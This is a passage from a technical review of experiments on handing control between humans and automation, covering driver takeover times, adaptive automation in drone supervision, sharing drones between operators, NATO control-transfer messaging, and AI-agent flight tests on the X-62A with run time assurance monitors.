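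Calling items "standard" saves time, but the relief may not know whether the outgoing person checked them or assumed nothing had changed. A short list for urgent reliefs would be safer. It could cover who has control, what the automation will do next, what happens if the link fails, any immediate hazard, and whether an approval to fire is still valid. One person should watch the aircraft throughout, and the relief should read back only the items that would be dangerous to get wrong. The full briefing could follow once the aircraft is in a stable position, preferably before the outgoing crew leaves the room.

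## Experiments on timing handoffs against workload and mission events

A relief crew can often postpone a handover until the aircraft is flying steadily, but automation that reaches its limits, usually in difficult conditions, may have to return control immediately. The operator is then busiest and, after a long spell of watching or doing something else, least aware of the vehicle's state. Drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* described systems that worked poorly at complicated intersections and in bad weather. One driver thought the system also disengaged on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little to detect.

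Experiments can deliberately vary when a handoff happens. Most car experiments test a machine returning control to a person, while most drone experiments test a machine taking over work from a person.

### How long drivers take

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined data from 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for the 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

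Comparisons within the same experiment show what changed the time:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds shorter |
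| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were given more time. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average. A slow takeover can therefore mean that the driver was careful, so takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also warned that the averages hide drivers who took much longer, and that these drivers are the ones who crash.

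### From the first touch to steady control

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found two common definitions. Some experimenters count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. The time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so it shows little about whether the handoff was badly timed.

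Drivers take longer to regain control of a car than to respond to a takeover request. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), they took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The longest times were 5.55 seconds for the first stage and 21.2 seconds for the second. The averages total about 7 seconds, which is the entire warning time in many experiments, while Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds.

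How well drivers control a vehicle after a 7-second warning depends heavily on their surroundings. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 drivers in a simulator at 100 km/h with a crash blocking the lane ahead. They varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that the drivers did until the request to take over. Everyone avoided the crash, but in denser traffic they braked and steered harder and came closer to a collision. Harder memory tasks also brought drivers closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, so recording only the drivers' inputs would not have revealed the added risk.

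Liang and colleagues found that drivers performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. They propose setting the warning time by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The experiment doesn't establish that the spare time caused the better performance. Every driver got 7 seconds of warning, so only those who took over within 1 second had 6 seconds left, and quick drivers may be better at avoiding crashes anyway. The formula would also, oddly, give a driver expected to need 3 seconds 9.35 seconds of warning, but a slower driver expected to need 3.1 seconds only 8.4.

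A much longer warning is not necessarily safer. According to the 2026 review, drivers may interpret a very early request as a false alarm or let their attention drift.

None of these times shows when a driver understands the situation again. Steady steering is some evidence of it, but the relief pilot in the 2009 Predator crash had steady control for about 13 minutes without realising there were mountains ahead.

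### Announced requests and silent failures

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster when they received a takeover request than when they had to notice the event themselves. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a far larger reduction of 64.7 percent. Comparisons across experiments can mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average time was shorter in conditions without a request (2.40 seconds) than in those with one (2.75 seconds), probably because many of the conditions without a request involved partly automated cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. The 0.58-second figure avoids this problem because it compares conditions within the same experiment.

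Even so, it understates the danger of a silent failure, because someone who never notices, like most of the pilots in one of Pizziol and colleagues' tests, has no takeover time to include in the average. A driver who responds to an unannounced event has at least seen something, such as a stopped car.

A request can also come too late to help much. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes after reaching the limits of their automation. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both intervals are shorter than the shortest average takeover time in the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected.

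### Interruptions while supervising several vehicles

An operator with several drones may be looking at one when another needs help. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) simulated a reconnaissance mission with one drone and one ground robot. Participants identified targets from the drone, steered the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls, and watched for icons that changed position on a map.

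In the first of two experiments, each with 16 young adults, participants missed more map changes when the robot's status bar was flashing to show that it needed help. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a military map in which people detected 79 percent of moved icons, but only 37 percent if a window closed at the same moment. A flashing takeover request could therefore make an operator miss the event that made the request necessary. Marking recent changes on the map until the operator acknowledges them would reduce that risk.

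Operators also need time to orient themselves when they switch to another vehicle. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an experiment on switching between the cameras of two drones. One display cut straight to the new camera, while another took 7.5 seconds to zoom out to a computer-generated overview and back in to the new view. Despite the delay, the transition helped operators decide where to move the new camera. The results also favoured letting operators control the overview themselves. The fastest transfer may not be the best if a few seconds of orientation improve the operator's first decision.

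Ruff and Calhoun also tested automating only part of a job. Participants assigned new tasks to several drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. They finished each step faster when both steps had the same level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced further evidence of mode errors in the mixed arrangement. Automating single steps to relieve a busy operator can therefore create confusion that cancels some of the benefit.

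### Switching when performance drops

Adaptive automation adjusts in real time how much the machine does. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins list poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers. Others include mission events, predictions of when the operator will struggle, and physiological signals such as brain activity.

In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested automation triggered by the participant's performance. Participants flew twelve five-minute missions. Halfway through some missions, software began identifying the drone's targets automatically, regardless of how the participant was performing. In others, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. In the rest, the participant got no help.

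| Measure | No help | Help at a fixed time | Help triggered by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The help clearly worked. The evidence for the trigger is much weaker, although the differences between the last two columns were statistically significant for every measure except the questions. The trigger switched the software on in 60 of the 64 missions that used it, so participants nearly always got the same help at the same moment as in the fixed-time missions. Better timing can therefore explain little of the 15-point gap in map changes noticed.

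Four map changes are also too few to judge an operator reliably. If an operator notices 30 percent of changes on average, and each is independent, they will still spot at least two of four about 35 percent of the time, and the trigger will then not provide help. Waiting for more observations would make the judgement more accurate but delay the help.

*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups: the level of automation changed with performance in one and with elapsed time in the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, but the performance trigger caused significantly more switches, and each switch is another chance for a mode error.

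They recommended a follow-up with "yoked" participants, each of whom gets the same switches at the same times as another person whose performance triggered them. If the person who triggered the switches does better, the cause must be the match between the switches and that person's needs. An experiment with 36 participants used this design to test switching based on brain signals and found a benefit from adaptive help.

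### Measuring workload from the body

Physiological triggers can act before the operator makes mistakes, but they can respond to misread signals. Afergan (2014) applied brain-signal triggers to planning drone routes, with two safeguards. The system acted only when its estimate of the operator's state was highly confident, and it changed only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to monitor. The first safeguard reduces false alarms but leaves some overloaded operators without help. The second couldn't apply to a transfer of control, because the operator always has reason to monitor who is flying the aircraft.

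More recent work, such as *One size does not fit all*, trains software to recognise several levels of workload from wearable sensors. Its data came from a simple flight-like simulator, but heat, movement and fear could change the same signals in a crew in combat.

Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* found that, across experiments published between 2000 and 2025, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. This supports using adaptive automation in general, but it doesn't show which trigger to use.

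### Who decides when to switch

An operator who foresees trouble can take control before the automation reaches its limits. One driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* avoided using the autopilot beside crowded tourist boardwalks. No trigger based on that driver's performance or pulse could have acted so early, because nothing had gone wrong yet.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, notes that choosing when to hand over control can burden pilots who are already overtaxed. Automation that switches itself avoids this burden but can surprise them. The review recommends clear signals of when and why control is moving, and ample warning before automation disengages.

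The operator's reaction to being judged also matters. In some experiments under high stress, people who controlled the switching felt more confident and used more active strategies. Triggers based on poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because the help felt like a reprimand. Johnson found healthier trust when the trigger was an event or the operator's state and the system made the reason for the switch clear.

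A reasonable compromise is for the system to propose a transfer and the operator to accept or postpone it. This fails if the operator is unconscious, or has misunderstood the situation and sees no reason to accept.

### Four rules for choosing the moment

The driving experiments indirectly support waiting for a lull before handing over control. With the same 7 seconds of warning, drivers controlled the car better in light traffic than in dense traffic. But operators can doze off during a quiet mission, a risk that many Predator crew members reported. A system that waits for a lull should also check that the operator is awake, for example by requiring a response before it releases control.

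Waiting for a task boundary means letting the operator finish one piece of work before asking for attention to another. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation, a target disappeared if the participant didn't identify it within six seconds. An interruption could easily make the participant miss the target, whereas waiting would delay the request by six seconds at most. The rule therefore suits short tasks better than long ones such as tracking a vehicle through a town, which could last an hour. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Ruff and Calhoun's results suggest moving closely linked tasks together, and control-room staff in the field studies briefly delayed handovers during critical activities, but none of these studies compared requests at a boundary with requests in the middle of a task.

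The drone experiments support giving work to the machine when the operator's workload passes a threshold, because an overloaded person benefits from having less to do. They don't support returning control as soon as workload falls back below that threshold. The system might do so just before the next peak, and small fluctuations around the threshold could pass control back and forth. It would be safer to wait for a sustained fall in workload and then ask the operator before returning control.

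Switching control whenever the operator asks makes use of what the operator knows and the system doesn't, and it minimizes surprises. It doesn't protect against silent failures, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem won't ask for a switch.

The direction of a transfer should determine whether workload or mission events take priority in timing it. Automation can start helping the operator when workload crosses a threshold, provided it announces the change, because receiving help demands little of the operator. Control should return to the operator during a lull between tasks, because the operator has to rebuild a picture of the situation after taking over. The operator should be able to request either change at any time.

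### When no lull comes

In combat, a system that waits for a lull may wait until the transfer is useless. Military researchers met a simpler form of this problem in deciding when to send messages to soldiers. Avionics (2005) interviewed Dylan Schmorrow, a US Navy officer, about a system that held back low- and medium-priority messages while a soldier was concentrating but sent high-priority ones at once. A transfer of control can use a similar exception, based on a deadline:

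latest time for the request = time until the event − time the operator needs to respond, understand and act

Suppose a drone will fly into a jammed area in 90 seconds, and its operator needs 45 seconds to take over, understand the situation and turn the aircraft. The system can wait up to 45 seconds for a lull before it has to ask. If lulls come at random, once a minute on average, the chance of getting one in time is:

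1 − e^(−45/60) ≈ 53 percent

If they come only once every five minutes, the chance falls to 14 percent. (All these figures are invented.) The objection is therefore largely right about intense fighting. The deadline prevents an endless wait, but most transfers would happen at the deadline, with the operator still busy.

To make those transfers easier, designers could have the system give an early notice that requires no action, then send the request. The few driving studies on the question found that people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request. The system could also send the request to a less busy crew member. If the deadline has already passed when the danger appears, asking the operator to take over won't help, so the automation has to respond first. In the earlier worked example, a transfer was worthwhile only if more than 27.5 seconds of the task remained.

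The accuracy of the deadline depends on the estimate of how long the operator needs. An average would be too short for many operators, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. A designer should use a time long enough for nearly all operators, which makes the deadline earlier and leaves less time to wait for a lull.

### From drivers and students to trained crews

Practice should make military crews faster than the average participant. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, analysed 753 simulated takeovers and found that repetition was one of the three strongest influences on performance, along with warning time and traffic density. But takeovers are unusually easy to anticipate in experiments. Liang and colleagues' drivers got nine requests in one session, each within a minute of switching on the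 automation, while a drone crew may watch an uneventful flight for hours before getting one.

Remote crews also have a harder job than drivers, who see the road as soon as they look up. A drone pilot has to piece the situation together from several displays, sometimes with a satellite delay. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people monitoring autonomous aircraft had lower situation awareness and a higher workload than those monitoring autonomous ground vehicles, because the task demanded more of them and they understood less of what was happening. Adding vibration to the display improved awareness for both kinds of vehicle without increasing workload.

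The available data on pilots also suggest longer times, such as delays of up to 37 seconds after the silent disconnection in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator.

The experiments also have limited realism. Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car, and according to the 2026 review, takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The drone experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues used paid volunteers aged 28 or younger, in five-minute missions where mistakes had no consequences.

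The better-supported effects probably run in the same direction for military crews, who are likely to respond faster with practice and a clear alert and to perform worse when they are already busy. The measured response times don't apply to them, so setting a deadline for a particular aircraft requires measuring its own crews at their own consoles, including after several quiet hours.

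## Experiments on moving uncrewed vehicles between operators

A driver who takes over a car has only that car to understand. An operator in a drone control room may have to accept a vehicle from a colleague while still running several others. Operators pass vehicles to each other for four main reasons:

- Uneven load: one operator's drones all find something at once, while a colleague's are flying over empty desert.
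- Lost links: a hill blocks one station's signal to a drone that another station can still reach.
- Changed tasks: a drone that was searching a road becomes the closest one to a building that another operator is guarding.
- Casualties: an attack wounds an operator or destroys a station, and someone else has to take over its vehicles without a briefing.

The receiving operator can usually see where a vehicle is and how much fuel it has, but not its history, such as which streets it has searched. Commands may still be pending, so the vehicle could turn several minutes after the handover on an instruction from its previous operator. A map also doesn't show why a vehicle is moving as it is. A drone may be circling because its operator expects a truck to reappear, or because nobody has given it a task.

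In *Tools and techniques for MOMU (multiple operator multiple UAV) environments*, Oron-Gilad, Porat and colleagues describe switching drones between operators as time-critical and mentally demanding. The receiving operator's other vehicles have to wait during the switch, and returning to them brings the usual difficulties of resuming an interrupted task.

### Sharing robots like calls in a call centre

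A team can avoid most handoffs by sharing a pool of vehicles instead of assigning them to particular operators. Any operator can then help any vehicle, as call-centre staff take the next caller. Under fixed assignment, each operator keeps the same vehicles throughout.

Queueing theory favours the pool, because no operator sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. Suppose that requests for help arrive at random and that most take a short time to handle but a few take much longer (an exponential distribution). For two operators, the average wait before someone responds is:

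separate queues: W = Sρ / (1 − ρ)

one shared queue: W = Sρ² / (1 − ρ²)

Here S is the average time needed to handle a request, and ρ is the fraction of time each operator is busy. If S is 30 seconds and ρ is 0.8, the average wait is 120 seconds with separate queues and 53 seconds with a shared one.

This assumes that operators can help an unfamiliar robot as quickly as one they have been following. If unfamiliarity adds just over 3 seconds to each request, ρ rises to about 0.89 and the wait in the shared queue returns to 120 seconds. A small loss of context can therefore cancel the advantage of sharing a queue when operators are busy. The effect of pooling is also harder to predict when requests differ in kind. *To pool or not to pool in call centers* (2008) found that pooling clearly reduced waiting for a single type of call, but found no single answer for several types.

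Researchers had pairs of operators search a damaged building for victims with 24 simulated robots, either controlling 12 each or sharing all 24. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), the operators had to set the robots' routes. Pairs with 12 robots each searched a larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. In *Teams for Teams*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) also tested robots that planned their own routes. Automatic route planning improved performance, but the effects of team organisation were equivocal. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) made the same kind of comparison in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* and warned that automatic route planning may weaken operators' situation awareness.

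In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey gave self-navigating robots to 24 pairs of people. In half of the pairs, the partners shared the robots. Each pair did three 25-minute searches.

| Measure | Shared pool | 12 robots each |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time spent driving robots by hand | 1,055 seconds | 1,167 seconds |
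| Time spent talking | 178 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Victim markers deleted | 8.3 | 6.0 (difference not significant) |

Operators in the shared pool reported a lower workload, and the busier member of each pair benefited more. Within the pool, pairs who talked more made fewer errors. *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, by Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues, reports a similar result for 52 people who worked in pairs to guide a robot swarm. Sharing robots did not necessarily raise their scores, but it reduced the swarm's energy use.

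The search tasks may have left little room for a shared pool to improve results. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* by Wang, Lewis and Chien, self-navigating robots could explore as much of the building without human help as with it. Sharing would matter more if one operator's vehicles suddenly came under attack.

Wang and colleagues also observed how 30 pairs organised themselves when they shared 24 robots. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 divided them up, and seven did something in between. The joint pairs found more victims than the divided pairs. But eight of the 11 joint pairs had self-navigating robots, compared with three of the 12 divided pairs, and self-navigation itself increased the number of victims found. After accounting for navigation, organisation still affected the number of victims found per square metre searched,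 so joint control may have a real but smaller advantage.

Dividing vehicles by type can work better than giving everyone an equal share. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, pairs of people used six robots to find bombs and eight to clear mines. The more unequally a pair divided the mine-clearing robots, the more mines it found (a correlation of 0.89). People in pairs also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone. This suggests they had spare capacity, which a team needs to move vehicles away from an overloaded operator.

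### Neglected robots and duplicated work

When operators share responsibility for a robot, each can assume that someone else is looking after it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, pairs who had to set routes by hand never gave instructions to about four of their 24 robots, according to the results section (the discussion says about three). Sharing may not have been the only cause, because an earlier experiment found that 12 robots were already at or beyond one person's limit.

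Two operators can also duplicate each other's work. Pairs who shared a pool of robots deleted nearly half of the victim markers they placed, compared with about 16 percent for operators with their own robots. Wang and colleagues attribute this to confusion over marking.

A more dangerous kind of duplication occurs when two people command the same robot. In Whetten and colleagues' simulation, partners could send opposing commands, and the robot carried out the last one it received. The first operator could then believe the robot was still following a route that the partner had replaced. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the display marked a robot as taken when someone was driving it by hand, but two operators could still try to drive the same robot and had to resolve the conflict by talking.

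Gao and colleagues also tested prompting operators to switch robots after 30 seconds with one, which could reduce neglect of the others. With fixed assignment, operators took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim who had come into view if they could ignore the prompt, 103 seconds without prompts, and 129 seconds if the software forced a switch five seconds after the prompt. The researchers suggest that forced switches caused delays by interrupting operators, who then had to regain situation awareness.

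Experienced military drone operators also duplicated work in a study by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. The operators had to watch a building and report vehicles entering and leaving. Some shared the drones in teams, while others controlled the same number alone.

| Operators and drones | Vehicles reported more than once | Time for the mission to settle down | Missed departures |
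|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, two drones | 15% | 10 minutes | 2% |
| One operator, two drones | 5% | 6 minutes | 2% |
| Three operators, three drones | 25% | 13 minutes | 1% |
| One operator with extra tools, three drones | 8% | 3.5 minutes | 3% |

The team of three missed fewer vehicles but took almost four times as long to settle down. Part of that difference may come from the tools, which the teams didn't have. With four drones, some people working alone neglected the fourth, while teams of four talked constantly and produced many duplicate reports. Each comparison included only five to eight operators.

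### Choosing which drone to ask for

These problems led the researchers to develop Castling Rays, a tool that shows an operator which drone has the best view of a target at any moment (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2010, *Castling rays a decision support tool for UAV-switching tasks*). A later version draws a line from each drone's camera to the point the camera is watching. It can also predict each drone's line of sight to another point, so the operator can see whether a building would block the view before asking a colleague for the drone.

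Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested shared control of simulated drones with six pairs of video-game players who had no military or drone experience. Each pair shared three or five drones for eight minutes at a time. One partner watched a building and the other a road. Before firing at an armed vehicle, an operator had to confirm the target with a second drone, which could mean borrowing one from their partner.

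To borrow a drone, an operator pressed a "request" button, and control passed instantly once the current holder approved. A holder who was too busy to notice the request could delay the transfer. Both partners could see every drone's video and flight path, but only one at a time could command each drone.

The pairs used manual controls, a set of tools that included Castling Rays, or "plays", single commands that make one or more drones carry out a whole task. They attacked the right targets 56 percent of the time with manual controls, 60 percent with plays and 32 percent with the tools. In the urban area, however, attacks took about 32 seconds with the tools and 65 seconds with manual controls.

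Castling Rays may not have caused the poor accuracy, because the set included two other tools. Participants rated its prediction feature low for usefulness, but they were new to the task and had little time to learn when it would help. Experienced operators in earlier interviews had thought such aids valuable. Fern and colleagues concluded that partners successfully moved drones to the most urgent task. They measured performance on attacks, tracking, marking and chat messages, but not on the handoffs themselves, so the results do not show how long approvals took or what receivers misunderstood.

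### How one station gives up a drone to another

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard that allows control stations and drones from different manufacturers to work together. The operator uses a common control system, and a software module for each type of aircraft translates its messages into commands the aircraft can follow. The standard defines five levels of interoperability:

1. Receiving the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another station.
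2. Receiving the sensor data directly from the drone.
3. Controlling the sensors or other payload.
4. Controlling the drone's flight, except for launch and recovery.
5. Controlling the whole flight, including launch and recovery.

Because payload control and flight control are separate levels, one station can point the camera while another flies the aircraft. An operator requesting "control" therefore has to specify which level.

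The messages and their order depend on the system, but in a simplified handoff, the receiving station requests a particular level of control from the aircraft's module. The current holder agrees and releases that level. The module then grants it to the receiving station, which starts sending commands. A message can get lost at any of these steps, or a delayed copy can arrive after circumstances have changed.

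| Message | If it gets lost | If an old copy arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The holder keeps control, which is safe unless a voice call has already led the holder to stop watching | The drone may go back to a station that has since passed it on |
| Release | The drone still obeys the old station, whose operator thinks it has gone | A station that has since regained control may lose it again |
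| Grant | The drone obeys a station whose operator is still waiting for control | An operator may believe that the drone has come back |

A lost grant message can create a control gap similar to the one on the USS John S. McCain. Resending it is a sensible remedy if the software can recognise repeats. Numbering each request and giving it an expiry time would let the module reject old copies. The drone should also regularly report who holds each level of control, so that operators at both stations can correct a mistaken belief even if they missed the original message.

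A perfect exchange of messages transfers only control of the drone. The operator handing it over still has to explain why the drone is there and which commands are pending, or the receiving station has to display that information.

### Fleets and drone wingmen in 2026

Interfaces for large fleets make it easier to see what each drone is doing. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) places a miniature three-dimensional city in front of an operator wearing a mixed-reality headset. The operator can let drones inspect buildings automatically, change their routes, or fly one by hand. When someone takes manual control of a drone, every view of the fleet shows the change.

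Six experienced pilots used it to supervise simulated fleets for seven minutes at a time.

| Fleet size | Score on questions about drone status (maximum 1) | Workload (out of 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 drones | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 drones | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

The pilots' knowledge of drone status fell sharply between five and ten drones, while output per drone barely changed. A team that monitored only output would have missed this decline, which would matter once a pilot had to brief someone else. The 15-drone fleet covered about 480 of the 532 available points, so a shortage of work may partly explain its lower output per drone.

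FleetScape has a single operator, so the study did not test handoffs between people. Some of its findings could still be useful for designing handoffs. An early version automatically zoomed in on and followed the selected drone, but pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. Two pilots suggested grouping drones, for example by building. An operator could then hand over a building and its drones together, with one explanation of the task.

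Control of drone wingmen, which fly alongside crewed aircraft, also passes between ground stations and aircrews. In an Australian weapons trial in December 2025, the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft took over supervision of an MQ-28 drone after it took off. Two months earlier, an American F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 drone in flight. A fighter pilot has less room for displays than a ground crew and may be manoeuvring or under attack, so a transfer procedure that works well between ground stations could be too demanding for a pilot.

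### Whether to move two vehicles

A team can estimate whether moving vehicles is worthwhile from two quantities: interaction time (IT), which is how long a vehicle needs an operator's attention, and neglect time (NT), which is how long it can then work alone. The simplest estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage, called fan-out, is:

fan-out = 1 + NT / IT

Suppose four operators have twelve vehicles. One operator has six, and the others have two each. Every vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 90 seconds, so the fan-out is four. (These figures are invented.)

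The overloaded operator needs 180 seconds to attend to all six vehicles. In that time, each vehicle gets 30 seconds of attention, works alone for 90 seconds and waits for 60. If no vehicles are moved to another operator, an average of two are waiting at any moment.

Moving one vehicle to each of two colleagues would leave the operator with four and those colleagues with three each. If everything ran regularly, no vehicle would have to wait. But suppose each handoff takes 45 seconds, during which the overloaded operator can do nothing else. In the worst case, the cost is:

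- 9 vehicle-minutes while all six vehicles wait through both handoffs;
- 3 vehicle-minutes while the four remaining vehicles wait their turn afterwards (0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds);
- an assumed 3 vehicle-minutes of delay to the receiving operators' own vehicles.

Moving the vehicles loses a total of 15 vehicle-minutes however long the overload lasts, so it is worthwhile only if the overload would have lasted more than 7.5 minutes. Leaving them where they are loses 10 vehicle-minutes in a five-minute burst of activity and 40 over 20 minutes.

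For a short burst, the operator could instead tell the two least important vehicles to hold in a safe place. This wastes as much vehicle time as leaving all six active, but it lets the operator choose which vehicles wait. For a longer burst, moving a third vehicle to the remaining colleague may be worthwhile, because an operator with four vehicles has no time to spare if one of them needs extra help.

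In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that any prediction of how many drones a person can control has to include the waits that human interaction causes, which could lead to a system failure. A wait does more harm for some vehicles than others. It may be worth handing off a drone that is about to lose sight of an armed truck, even if doing so increases the total waiting time.

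The calculation is less reliable in combat. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), points out that neglect time and interaction time are useful only if operators can predict when vehicles will need attention, which they often cannot do during fighting. A team could still use the calculation before a mission to decide how much spare capacity to keep and which vehicles to move first if an operator becomes overloaded.

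## Flight and sea trials of autonomous military vehicles

The experiments on shared robots and drones mostly used simulators, where a bad transfer of control could not hurt anyone. Live trials put crews, aircraft and ships at risk, so their organisers usually keep experts on board, restrict what the software can do and rehearse the transfers. These precautions also make the transfers easier than those a military crew would face.

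### How control passes in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. Since December 2022 the software has included AI agents, many of which learned to fight by practising in simulation. A pilot hands control to the agent by pressing a button. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is based, the safety pilots on board can disengage the AI independently.

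The aircraft's "safety trip" can also remove the agent from control. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes a system that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and then transfers control to a safety pilot.

The pilot therefore receives an aircraft that is already recovering, unlike the crew of Air France 447. But Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still seem to be going wrong early in the recovery, and that "you have to almost take a breath for a second". A pilot who had never experienced a trip might try to intervene too early.

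Dogfights had additional limits. According to *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a company that built some of the agents, the criteria for stopping a fight included descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights with AI agents in the first half of December 2022. Defense News (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the two pilots switched between agents but never had to take over. The totals may only partly overlap, because some of the December flights belonged to a second research programme.

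No takeovers in 21 flights is a good result from a small sample. If the flights were independent and equally risky, a takeover rate of 13 percent per flight would still give about a 5 percent chance of no takeovers in 21 flights. But the flights differed, since engineers could swap agents in minutes and revise them between flights. According to Shield AI's account, pilots found the early agents too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and engineers added a rule to slow the approach. The pilots evidently disliked some of the flying but did not consider it dangerous enough to take over.

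The published count also leaves out safety trips. A trip gives the pilot control without anyone touching the disengage switch, so a flight could include several trips and still have no pilot takeovers.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights that year in which an agent used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet 27 times. The company does not report the number of takeovers or trips. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that in April a parallel programme installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

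### Monitors that overrule a learned controller

Engineers cannot easily prove that a neural network will always fly safely. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. An alternative, run time assurance, places a separate monitor between the learned controller and the aircraft. The monitor checks whether the aircraft would remain safe if it carried out each command. It passes safe commands through unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones.

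Monitors intervene in different ways:

- A filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft within its limits.
- A switching monitor substitutes a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the agent. The F-16's ground-collision system works similarly with a human pilot.
- A latched monitor keeps control until the aircraft meets a set condition, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

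One kind of filter solves this problem many times a second:

choose u to minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Here u_des is the command the agent issues, u is the command the aircraft receives, and x is the aircraft's state. Each BC_i is a constraint that becomes stricter as the aircraft approaches limit i, such as the minimum distance from another aircraft.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test in which an AI-controlled wingman joins formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter would first correct the agent. If that failed, the test aircraft's safety trips would disconnect both the agent and the filter, and the safety pilot would be the last defence. The trips confine experiments to a small part of the aircraft's normal flight envelope, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

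Their method examines whether each control action could be dangerous if it happened at the wrong time, lasted too long, ended too soon, happened when it should not, or did not happen when needed. For example, a switching monitor could prevent a collision but then return control to the agent before the two aircraft were safely apart.

### A gradual transfer at the edge of the envelope

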